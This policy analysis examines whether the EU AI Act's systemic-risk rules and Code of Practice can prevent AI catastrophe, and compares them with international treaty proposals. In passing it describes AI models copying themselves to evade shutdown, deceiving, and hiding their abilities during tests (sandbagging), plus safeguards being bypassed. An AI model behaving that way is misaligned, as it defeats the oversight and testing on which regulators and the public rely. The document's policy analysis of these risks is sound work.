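# Can the EU's AI Act address catastrophic AI risk, and how does it compare with an international treaty?

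## Catastrophic AI risk, the AI Act and international treaties in outline

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Most of the Act deals with fairly ordinary products, such as recruitment software and credit scoring. A smaller part deals with models whose failure or abuse could cause very large-scale damage. People disagree about whether that part can do much to prevent a catastrophe, and some want an international treaty, either alongside the Act or instead of it.

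### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems such as electricity or food supply. An existential risk is worse because it threatens human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) counts as existential any risk of premature extinction or of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future. This definition includes disasters that everyone could survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

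Some people think an existential catastrophe would be far worse than any lesser one. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the second also prevents all future lives. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people were alive at any time for another billion years, each living about a century, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. This calculation counts a possible future life the same as a present one, which Bostrom adopts as a simplifying assumption. People can worry about AI without accepting that assumption.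 A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not be existential, but preventing it would still justify extensive legislation.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are much less firm than definitions of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a ban, reports that many experts see roughly a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. That is a summary of opinions, and it comes from people who want the ban. Bostrom conceded that older estimates of existential risk from all causes, typically 10–20% for this century, also rely heavily on subjective judgement.

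AI might lead to a catastrophe by three main routes, of which deliberate misuse is the easiest to picture. A small group that wants to start an epidemic but lacks the training could use an AI model to guide it through the laboratory work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which warned that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. This consensus statement is evidence of what experts believe, rather than an experiment with novices in a laboratory.

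Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself onto computers that its developer does not run, and keep working there after the developer has tried to switch it off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Under this definition, a system that escaped control but that engineers could quickly delete would not qualify.

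Experts disagree widely about loss of control. In early 2026, Computer Weekly summarised the Safety Report's view that AI systems could not yet cause it and that the evidence did not settle when or how they might. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak plausibility for these scenarios, but still recommended monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours a halt, call loss of control the default outcome if developers build superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) in the near term. Experts disagree partly about timing and partly because they have different systems in mind, either present models or a future superintelligence.

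The third route is conflict between states. A government convinced that a rival's AI project will soon give it a decisive military advantage could sabotage the rival's data centres, and the rival might strike back. Barnett and Scher include war between great powers among their core risks, along with the permanent tyranny already mentioned.

The Act uses none of this vocabulary. Its term is "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that arises from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. One of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, which appears on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, gives many examples, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, "unintended issues of control", models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. The list covers the first two routes and many lesser harms, but it doesn't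 mention extinction or war between states. The term has a different meaning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where "systemic risks" include disruption of the labour market, and loss of control is listed under malfunctions instead.

### What a regulation does and what a treaty does

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it is binding in its entirety in all 27 member states, and no national parliament has to turn it into national law first. People can rely on a regulation directly in national courts, according to the *Regulation* entry in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Fines under the Act go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, according to a National Law Review guide for executives. Regulators can also force a product or a model off the EU market. The Act applies to companies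 anywhere in the world, but only if they place AI on that market or people in the EU use its output.

A treaty is an agreement between states, and it binds only the states that join. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not quite absolute. A state usually joins by signing the treaty, which signals support, and later ratifying it, which makes the state a full party. Each state then has to carry out the treaty at home, normally through its own laws and regulators.

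One binding treaty on AI already exists, but it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024 and counted 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty register, on Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page, lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan as signatories, but not China. It shows one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and had still not taken effect in September 2026, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Until it does, signatories must avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, but this is a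 weak obligation. Even once the convention is in force, its main body will be a conference of the parties that can interpret it and monitor its implementation but cannot punish violations.

The delay is weak evidence of how quickly governments would act on a treaty about mass death. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and governments might move faster or slower on a different subject. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would use the AI Act to apply it to private companies, which shows that a regulation can enforce obligations set by a treaty.

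### Four tiers, and one that came later

The Act sorts AI systems, meaning finished products and applications, by what people use them for. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page lists four levels of risk. The Act bans systems of unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and "nudifier" apps, which the EU added in 2026. High-risk systems, such as those that help to diagnose disease or choose between job applicants, must meet strict requirements on testing, transparency and human supervision before they reach the market. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must tell users that they are dealing with AI. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, is minimal risk and largely free of obligations. The high-risk tier takes up most of the law's text, although the Commission originally expected it to cover no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications. The amendment of July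 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

All four tiers were in the Commission's first draft of April 2021, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) shows. That draft followed the pattern of European product safety law and assessed a system by its intended purpose. *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 assessment by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes this as roughly the application that the developer has in mind. The approach works well for software that only grades school exams, but badly for a model that can also write code and discuss virology. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) argues that, in legal terms, a system with no specific purpose has nothing to tie it to a risk category.

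*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces how the Act's treatment of these models changed during the negotiations. Under the 2021 draft, a company that supplied an underlying model had few duties beyond cooperating with the firms that built products on it. The Commission had in mind narrow models that did one job, such as classifying images. Later that year Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council (where national governments negotiate), proposed explicitly excluding general-purpose AI. France, which held the presidency in the first half of 2022, instead proposed a new title of the Act to cover such systems. The Council's common position of 6 December 2022 extended some high-risk duties to their providers but left the details for later. It also left a large loophole, since a provider could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its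 terms of use.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million users, and in June the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that set requirements for the models themselves. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that resisted Parliament's approach that autumn. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours. It gave all providers of general-purpose models basic documentation duties, and providers of models with systemic risk heavier ones. Kutterer had to work from a leaked draft of the deal, but the structure she describes is the one in the law today.

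Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states on its *Risk levels* page that the four levels apply only to AI systems and that general-purpose models have their own requirements. A model can therefore fall under the heavier duties whatever its provider intends it for. The Act as a whole still takes a product safety approach. It covers placing AI on the market, putting it into service and using it, and it excludes systems built purely for scientific research. Much of the criticism of the Act as a defence against catastrophe starts from that approach.

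### Training compute

The Act's first test for whether a model has systemic risk is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out while training the model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has systemic risk.

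An invented example gives a feel for the size. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each of which gets through 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second on the training job. Together they manage 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second. Then

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A tenth as many chips would reach the same line in about 290 days, and the law would treat the two runs alike, because it counts the total and ignores the speed. (The same letters often stand for operations *per second*, a measure of how fast a computer is. Even Kutterer's paper mixes the two up in a footnote.)

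The Act uses compute as a proxy for a model's capability. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but better hardware and methods change how much capability a given number of operations yields, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate measure over time. The Act partly accounts for this by letting the Commission move the threshold or designate a model below it, and by letting a provider argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. The Centre for Future Generations judged the test imperfect but the best available in 2024.

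### The two questions and the main positions

Gstrein and colleagues note that, as early as 2023, ChatGPT's popularity had led to calls for both specific laws on general-purpose AI and binding international treaties. These calls raise two questions. The first is whether the AI Act is adequate, meaning that its rules, if the Commission enforces them, would substantially reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The second is whether a treaty would substitute for the Act or complement it. An answer to the first question does not determine the answer to the second. Somebody might think the Act works in Europe and still want a treaty to cover developers who never sell there, while somebody else might find the Act too weak and also think a treaty is hopeless.

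One group holds that the Act is adequate for addressing catastrophic risk as long as the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, uses its powers. Safety-focused critics, including the Centre for Future Generations, call the Act a start but say it leaves out the stages and actors that matter most. Other critics object to building rules around extreme risk at all because, according to Portfolio, they think the panic hides present problems such as discriminatory algorithms and market concentration.

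Advocates of a treaty disagree mainly about how much it should forbid, and when. Supporters of a halt treaty want a ban on work towards superintelligence until it is judged safe, which could take decades. Supporters of a conditional treaty would require a pause only if an agreed danger signal appears. Supporters of a framework convention want states to agree on general aims and institutions first and leave detailed duties to later protocols.

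## What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

Articles 51 to 56 of the Act set out which models the systemic risk rules cover and what providers must do, Articles 88 to 94 give the Commission its powers, and Article 101 sets the fines. A provider must determine whether its model falls under the rules, notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks itself, and report serious incidents. It does not need approval before releasing the model, so the regime is much lighter than the one for new medicines, which regulators must authorise before sale.

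### What counts as systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

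A model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus easily fits this definition. The danger comes from what the model can do, the harm to public health is foreseeable, and every app built on the model could pass on the ability. A badly designed hospital app that gives patients the wrong dose does not fit, even if people die, because the fault is in one product, and the Act's high-risk tier is meant for such cases.

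Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the test is relative. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the set of covered models may change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts. This keeps a small regulator's attention on the newest models, but it is an odd way to measure danger, because a model that can help design a pathogen keeps that ability when a competitor releases a better one.

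Recital 110 adds that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. It also lists the model's autonomy and access to tools as factors. Recitals create no duties themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do.

### Classification and notification

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and can generate language, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page. The presumption of systemic risk starts a hundred times higher, at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Under recital 111, the count is cumulative and includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

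The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two routes to classification. A model qualifies if suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model can therefore qualify below the compute threshold. If a company trained one with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and it performed as well as the best in the world, it would still meet the capability test. But the presumption would not apply, so classification would depend on the company judging its own model honestly or the Commission noticing it.

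The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission explains in its answers to frequently asked questions that autonomy and tool use can also be decisive, which matters for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code). The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

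The Commission also has to update the compute threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, through a kind of secondary legislation called a delegated act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restated the current rule that such an act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. This is far quicker than amending the Act, but still slow compared with the pace at which companies release models.

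A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability test "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The two weeks can therefore start long before the model meets the test. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, in the recitals, providers are assumed to know in advance, because a large training run takes a lot of planning and computing power has to be allocated first. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission accordingly expects providers to estimate the total computing power before the main run begins.

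With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. A company whose expensive training run produced a mediocre model might succeed by showing poor results on a wide range of tests. Promising to add good safeguards probably would not be enough, since safeguards reduce a risk without changing the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

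A provider gains little by not notifying the Commission, which can designate a model as posing systemic risk as soon as it learns of it. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of such models, without disclosing trade secrets. Its guidelines on these rules are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

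### The four duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists as technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models have systemic risk.

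For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from developing, selling or using the model. How far this duty covers models that a company uses only internally is disputed. The provider must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Finally, it must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

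The fourth duty is to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity, which helps prevent misuse. The core of a trained model is a file of numbers called its weights. Anyone who steals this file can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Poor security could therefore lead to a disaster even if the provider did everything else well.

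Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much, which tests to run or what counts as "undue delay". A provider can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice or, once one exists, a European harmonised standard, which is a technical specification that the EU has formally recognised. *Article 55*, as reproduced on euaiact.com, requires a provider that does neither to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Complying with a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the provider has met its duties, but following a code does not.

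### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. They apply only to providers that have models with systemic risk and choose to sign.

Signatories to the Code must assess four risks. The first is that the model makes attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier to carry out or more damaging. The second is loss of control, and the Code's examples of possible sources include deception, self-replication and a model improving other AI systems on its own. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, especially on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.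 Signatories must assess all four even if their engineers think one is far-fetched, and they must also look for other systemic risks.

Like recital 110, the list leaves out war between states over AI, which a single company could do little about anyway.

Each signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and manage these risks. It has to confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release, and it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Framework sets trigger points for lighter tests during development, such as each time the company has used a certain amount of compute. It also includes an estimate of when the company will build a model that passes the highest danger level its models have reached so far.

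The company must complete a full assessment before releasing a model. It describes how harm could come about, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. They must also consider whether the model is hiding its abilities, which is known as sandbagging.

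The company then compares the results with its own risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined by a model's capabilities. An invented example for biology is "the model can help someone with a biology degree, but no laboratory experience, complete most steps of growing a listed pathogen". For each of the four specified risks, the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable and which safeguards that tier requires. It must also leave a safety margin for test errors and for abilities that people discover after release.

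Under the Code, the provider itself decides whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and it may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges that they are. Otherwise, it must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold back, restrict or withdraw it. These commitments are demanding as written, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Each company must, however, send its written reasoning to a regulator that can challenge it, which limits its discretion.

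The company must send that reasoning to the AI Office in a model report by the time the model reaches the market. In the report, the company explains why it went ahead, under what conditions its argument would no longer hold, and what the tests found. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 working days later. The AI Office may therefore see the full argument only after people have started using the model. The company must update the report when something important changes, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

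The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is for a company that searched early, for instance through a public call, and could not find anyone qualified. That company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable, since few people can competently test a model for help with biological weapons, but it could leave outside testing missing where qualified evaluators are scarcest.

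Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, including outside criminals and its own staff. It must guard the model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, and it must assess the risk of publishing them beforehand.

For incidents the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. They run from the time the provider learns that its model was involved:

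| Type of incident | Initial report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

While the incident is unresolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Providers have more time to report a death than a data breach, possibly because it often takes longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death than to see that someone has stolen a file.

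### What the Commission can do

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the work to the AI Office. National regulators can ask the Commission to act. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89, and the scientific panel can send an alert under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

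The AI Office usually starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, it may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the panel. It must first consult the Board, which represents the member states, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that independent experts can carry out the tests through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or other technical means, including source code. Each request must give its legal basis, reasons, deadline and the possible fines, as Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* sets out. The Commission has also adopted a regulation with detailed procedures for evaluations and fines.

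The strongest powers are in Article 93, which the European Commission's *Article 93* page gives in full. The Commission can require a provider to meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law calls these "requests", but they work much like orders because a provider that ignores one risks a fine. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

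Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to mitigate a risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", but it can order a model to be restricted or recalled if that is necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this sets a lower bar for the harsher measure, although EU law requires any such decision to be proportionate, and a court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall. The article also has no emergency procedure for suspending a model during an evaluation, and it sets no time limit on the dialogue. These gaps would matter most if a model proved dangerous within days of its release.

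Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% cap given in some press reports applies to banned practices, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* page shows. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum Article 101 fine is €600 million, rather than €1.4 billion.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code. That gives companies a reason to sign, but the Commission can still fine signatories. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the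 fine.

### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the duties for models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, and most of the relevant providers signed the Code. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

| Date | What takes effect |
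|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to newly released general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties apply to models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
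| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

A model released on 1 August 2025 thus gets two more years to comply than one released the next day. This probably matters little for catastrophic risk, since the newest models are generally the most capable. It would matter more if people found new and dangerous uses for an older model, perhaps by connecting it to better tools.

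The Digital Omnibus on AI is the amending law of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It drew attention mainly because it delayed the high-risk duties. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and so were many national authorities. The Commission had proposed starting these duties once the standards were ready, with a final deadline. The law instead set the fixed dates in the table.

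The EU did not relax the AI Act's rules on systemic risk when it made the changes reported as a delay to the Act. It left Articles 51 to 55, 88 to 94 and 101 unchanged, along with the grace period for older models, but amended Article 56, on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code formal legal approval through an implementing act and now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the law's recitals, codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the formal step was not strictly necessary.

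Other amendments indirectly strengthen the AI Office's position. The Office now has exclusive authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. For these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties until a company complies. The articles on models give it no comparable right to enter premises, but inspecting a product might turn up evidence about the model, since the same company developed both. The amending law allows the Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The model rules are part of the same regulation, so the Office could argue that it may use the evidence to enforce them, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

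The amending law also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But this is subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a specific number of staff.

### A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion has signed the Code and plans to train a new model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It uses the data centre from the earlier example, which gets through 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Training will take

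3 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 7.5 million seconds,

or about 87 days. The board approves the plan on 4 January 2027 and training starts on 1 February. The model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on about 2 March, but the company can't wait until then to notify the Commission. It knew on 4 January that the model would cross the line, so it has to notify by 18 January, before training has even begun. If it does so on the last day, it must also confirm its Framework by 15 February.

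The company tests the model at its trigger points during the spring and finishes training at the end of April. It then carries out the full assessment and brings in outside evaluators. They find that the model knows a lot about virology but its safeguards block dangerous requests. The company judges the risk acceptable, sends its model report to the AI Office and releases the model on 1 July, without having needed the Commission's permission at any stage.

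In September, researchers discover a simple way to get round the safeguards, and the scientific panel alerts the AI Office. The Office requests the company's test records, which show that nobody tried this technique but do not establish how much the model would help a novice. After consulting the Board, the Office appoints independent experts to test the model through an API. The experts conclude that it gives a novice substantial help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

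The Commission now has its "serious and substantiated concern". In a structured dialogue, the company might offer to filter biological questions more strictly and to give only vetted laboratories full access. If the Commission accepted, it could make those commitments binding and take no further action. If the company offered nothing, or offered filters that failed again in testing, the Commission could require it to reduce the risk, restrict the model to vetted customers in the EU, or take the model off the EU market.

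If the company refused, the Commission could send preliminary findings, hear its defence and fine it up to €600 million. The company could challenge the fine in the Court of Justice. Meanwhile, the model could remain available outside the EU, because the power to restrict or withdraw a model covers only the EU market. If the company had published the weights in July, a recall could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

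## The case that the AI Act is adequate if it is enforced

The Commission says the Act gives it the tools it needs. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Reuters in October 2026 that Europe is "well equipped" and that the law covers a model's whole life cycle.

Virkkunen has a fairly modest set of dangers in mind. She thinks today's risks lie mainly in cybersecurity, and she treats biological weapons and terrorists with powerful models as problems for the future. Some people in the industry warn that AI might one day wipe out humanity, but she said that month that such statements could be marketing, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, agency report on cash.ch). A critic who expects superintelligence within a few years wants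 the Act to solve a much harder problem.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts with the law's coverage of catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics and AI models that escape human control. Both fall under the four risks named in the Code of Practice, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named the same four when enforcement began.

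Defenders also stress that the Act's duties are binding and specific. *Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, contrasts the Act with the AI safety documents of other governments and international bodies, which it calls broad, non-binding principles with weak enforcement. A regulator can prove that a company failed to report a serious incident, but not that it broke a principle such as "AI should be safe".

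Elcano's analysis only partly supports this case, however. It checked the Act against nine malicious uses of AI and found extensive coverage of just one, state surveillance. Four others, including disinformation and cyberattacks, get partial coverage. The remaining four, which include biological and chemical weapons and "intentional rogue AIs" (autonomous systems that someone releases to do harm), get no direct coverage. For these two, Elcano found only the general duties on risk management and incident reporting for models with systemic risk and, to some extent, the human oversight rules for high-risk systems.

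According to Elcano, the gaps are partly deliberate. Making a bioweapon was already a crime, so the drafters saw no need to ban it again. But Elcano argues that the threat of prosecution is a weak deterrent when AI makes the crime so much easier. Elcano also judges the Act partly on whether other countries could copy it without importing the rest of EU law. Its score on biological weapons is probably too harsh as a judgement of safety inside the EU, because the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess that risk. A developer that refuses to sign has only the Act's general wording to follow.

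Virkkunen's claim about the whole life cycle is hard to reconcile with a Commission official's explanation in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official says the Commission will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but the Act becomes applicable if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act applies to a dangerous test only after it has gone wrong, and some lawyers doubt that it applies even then.

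Developers also have to show their safeguards to somebody outside the company. They submit the documents that the Act and the Code require through the European Commission's secure platform. The AI Office can then compare different companies' frameworks. If one company plans for theft by its own staff and another does not, the Office can ask the second one why.

If the answers are poor, the Commission can inspect the model and ultimately withdraw it. Before August 2026, it depended on developers' goodwill for access. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the American developer Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its model Mythos. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that such access would become mandatory where necessary from August. The regulation setting out the detailed procedure entered into force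 on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The Commission prefers to use its formal powers only when talking to a company is not enough. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and companies discuss how to improve safety practices, as a first tool of choice. This is a reasonable way to run a small regulator, since a company has more reason to cooperate when it knows that formal enforcement can follow. But it also makes the regime hard to judge from outside, because the public may never hear whether a private conversation led a company to add a safeguard or achieved nothing.

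Defenders also point out that the law can change as the technology does. The European Commission says the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is under review, and the Code can be revised without reopening the Act. The Act has also begun to cover a gap that Elcano complained about, which was that it did not directly address non-consensual intimate images. An amendment in July 2026 banned "nudifier" apps, but this took a full amending law. Before enforcement began, the Commission had invited bids for technical help with evaluating AI agents, but it still described its thinking on regulating them as "only preliminary". Agents then caused the incidents that gave the AI Office its first big test.

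Finally, the Act already exists, whereas the Council of Europe's convention was still not in force when the AI Office began sending companies questions. This is a strong argument against waiting for a treaty, though not against negotiating one in the meantime.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its formal powers in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, and he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A legal note on Mondaq says 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, both reported the requests on 26 August. (The 29th was also a Saturday.)

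Reports differ on how many companies were asked about safety. The Commission said on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Borak's report, which cites a Commission spokesman, gives the same total for questions about safety, security and training, but Euractiv and Mondaq apply the figure of 30 to copyright alone. Virkkunen later told Polish reporters that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Those numbers add up to roughly the Commission's total, so her breakdown is probably right. Only about a third of the requests therefore had much to do with catastrophic risk.

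The safety requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, which Virkkunen told Euractiv included stopping "humans or AI" from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside testers get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

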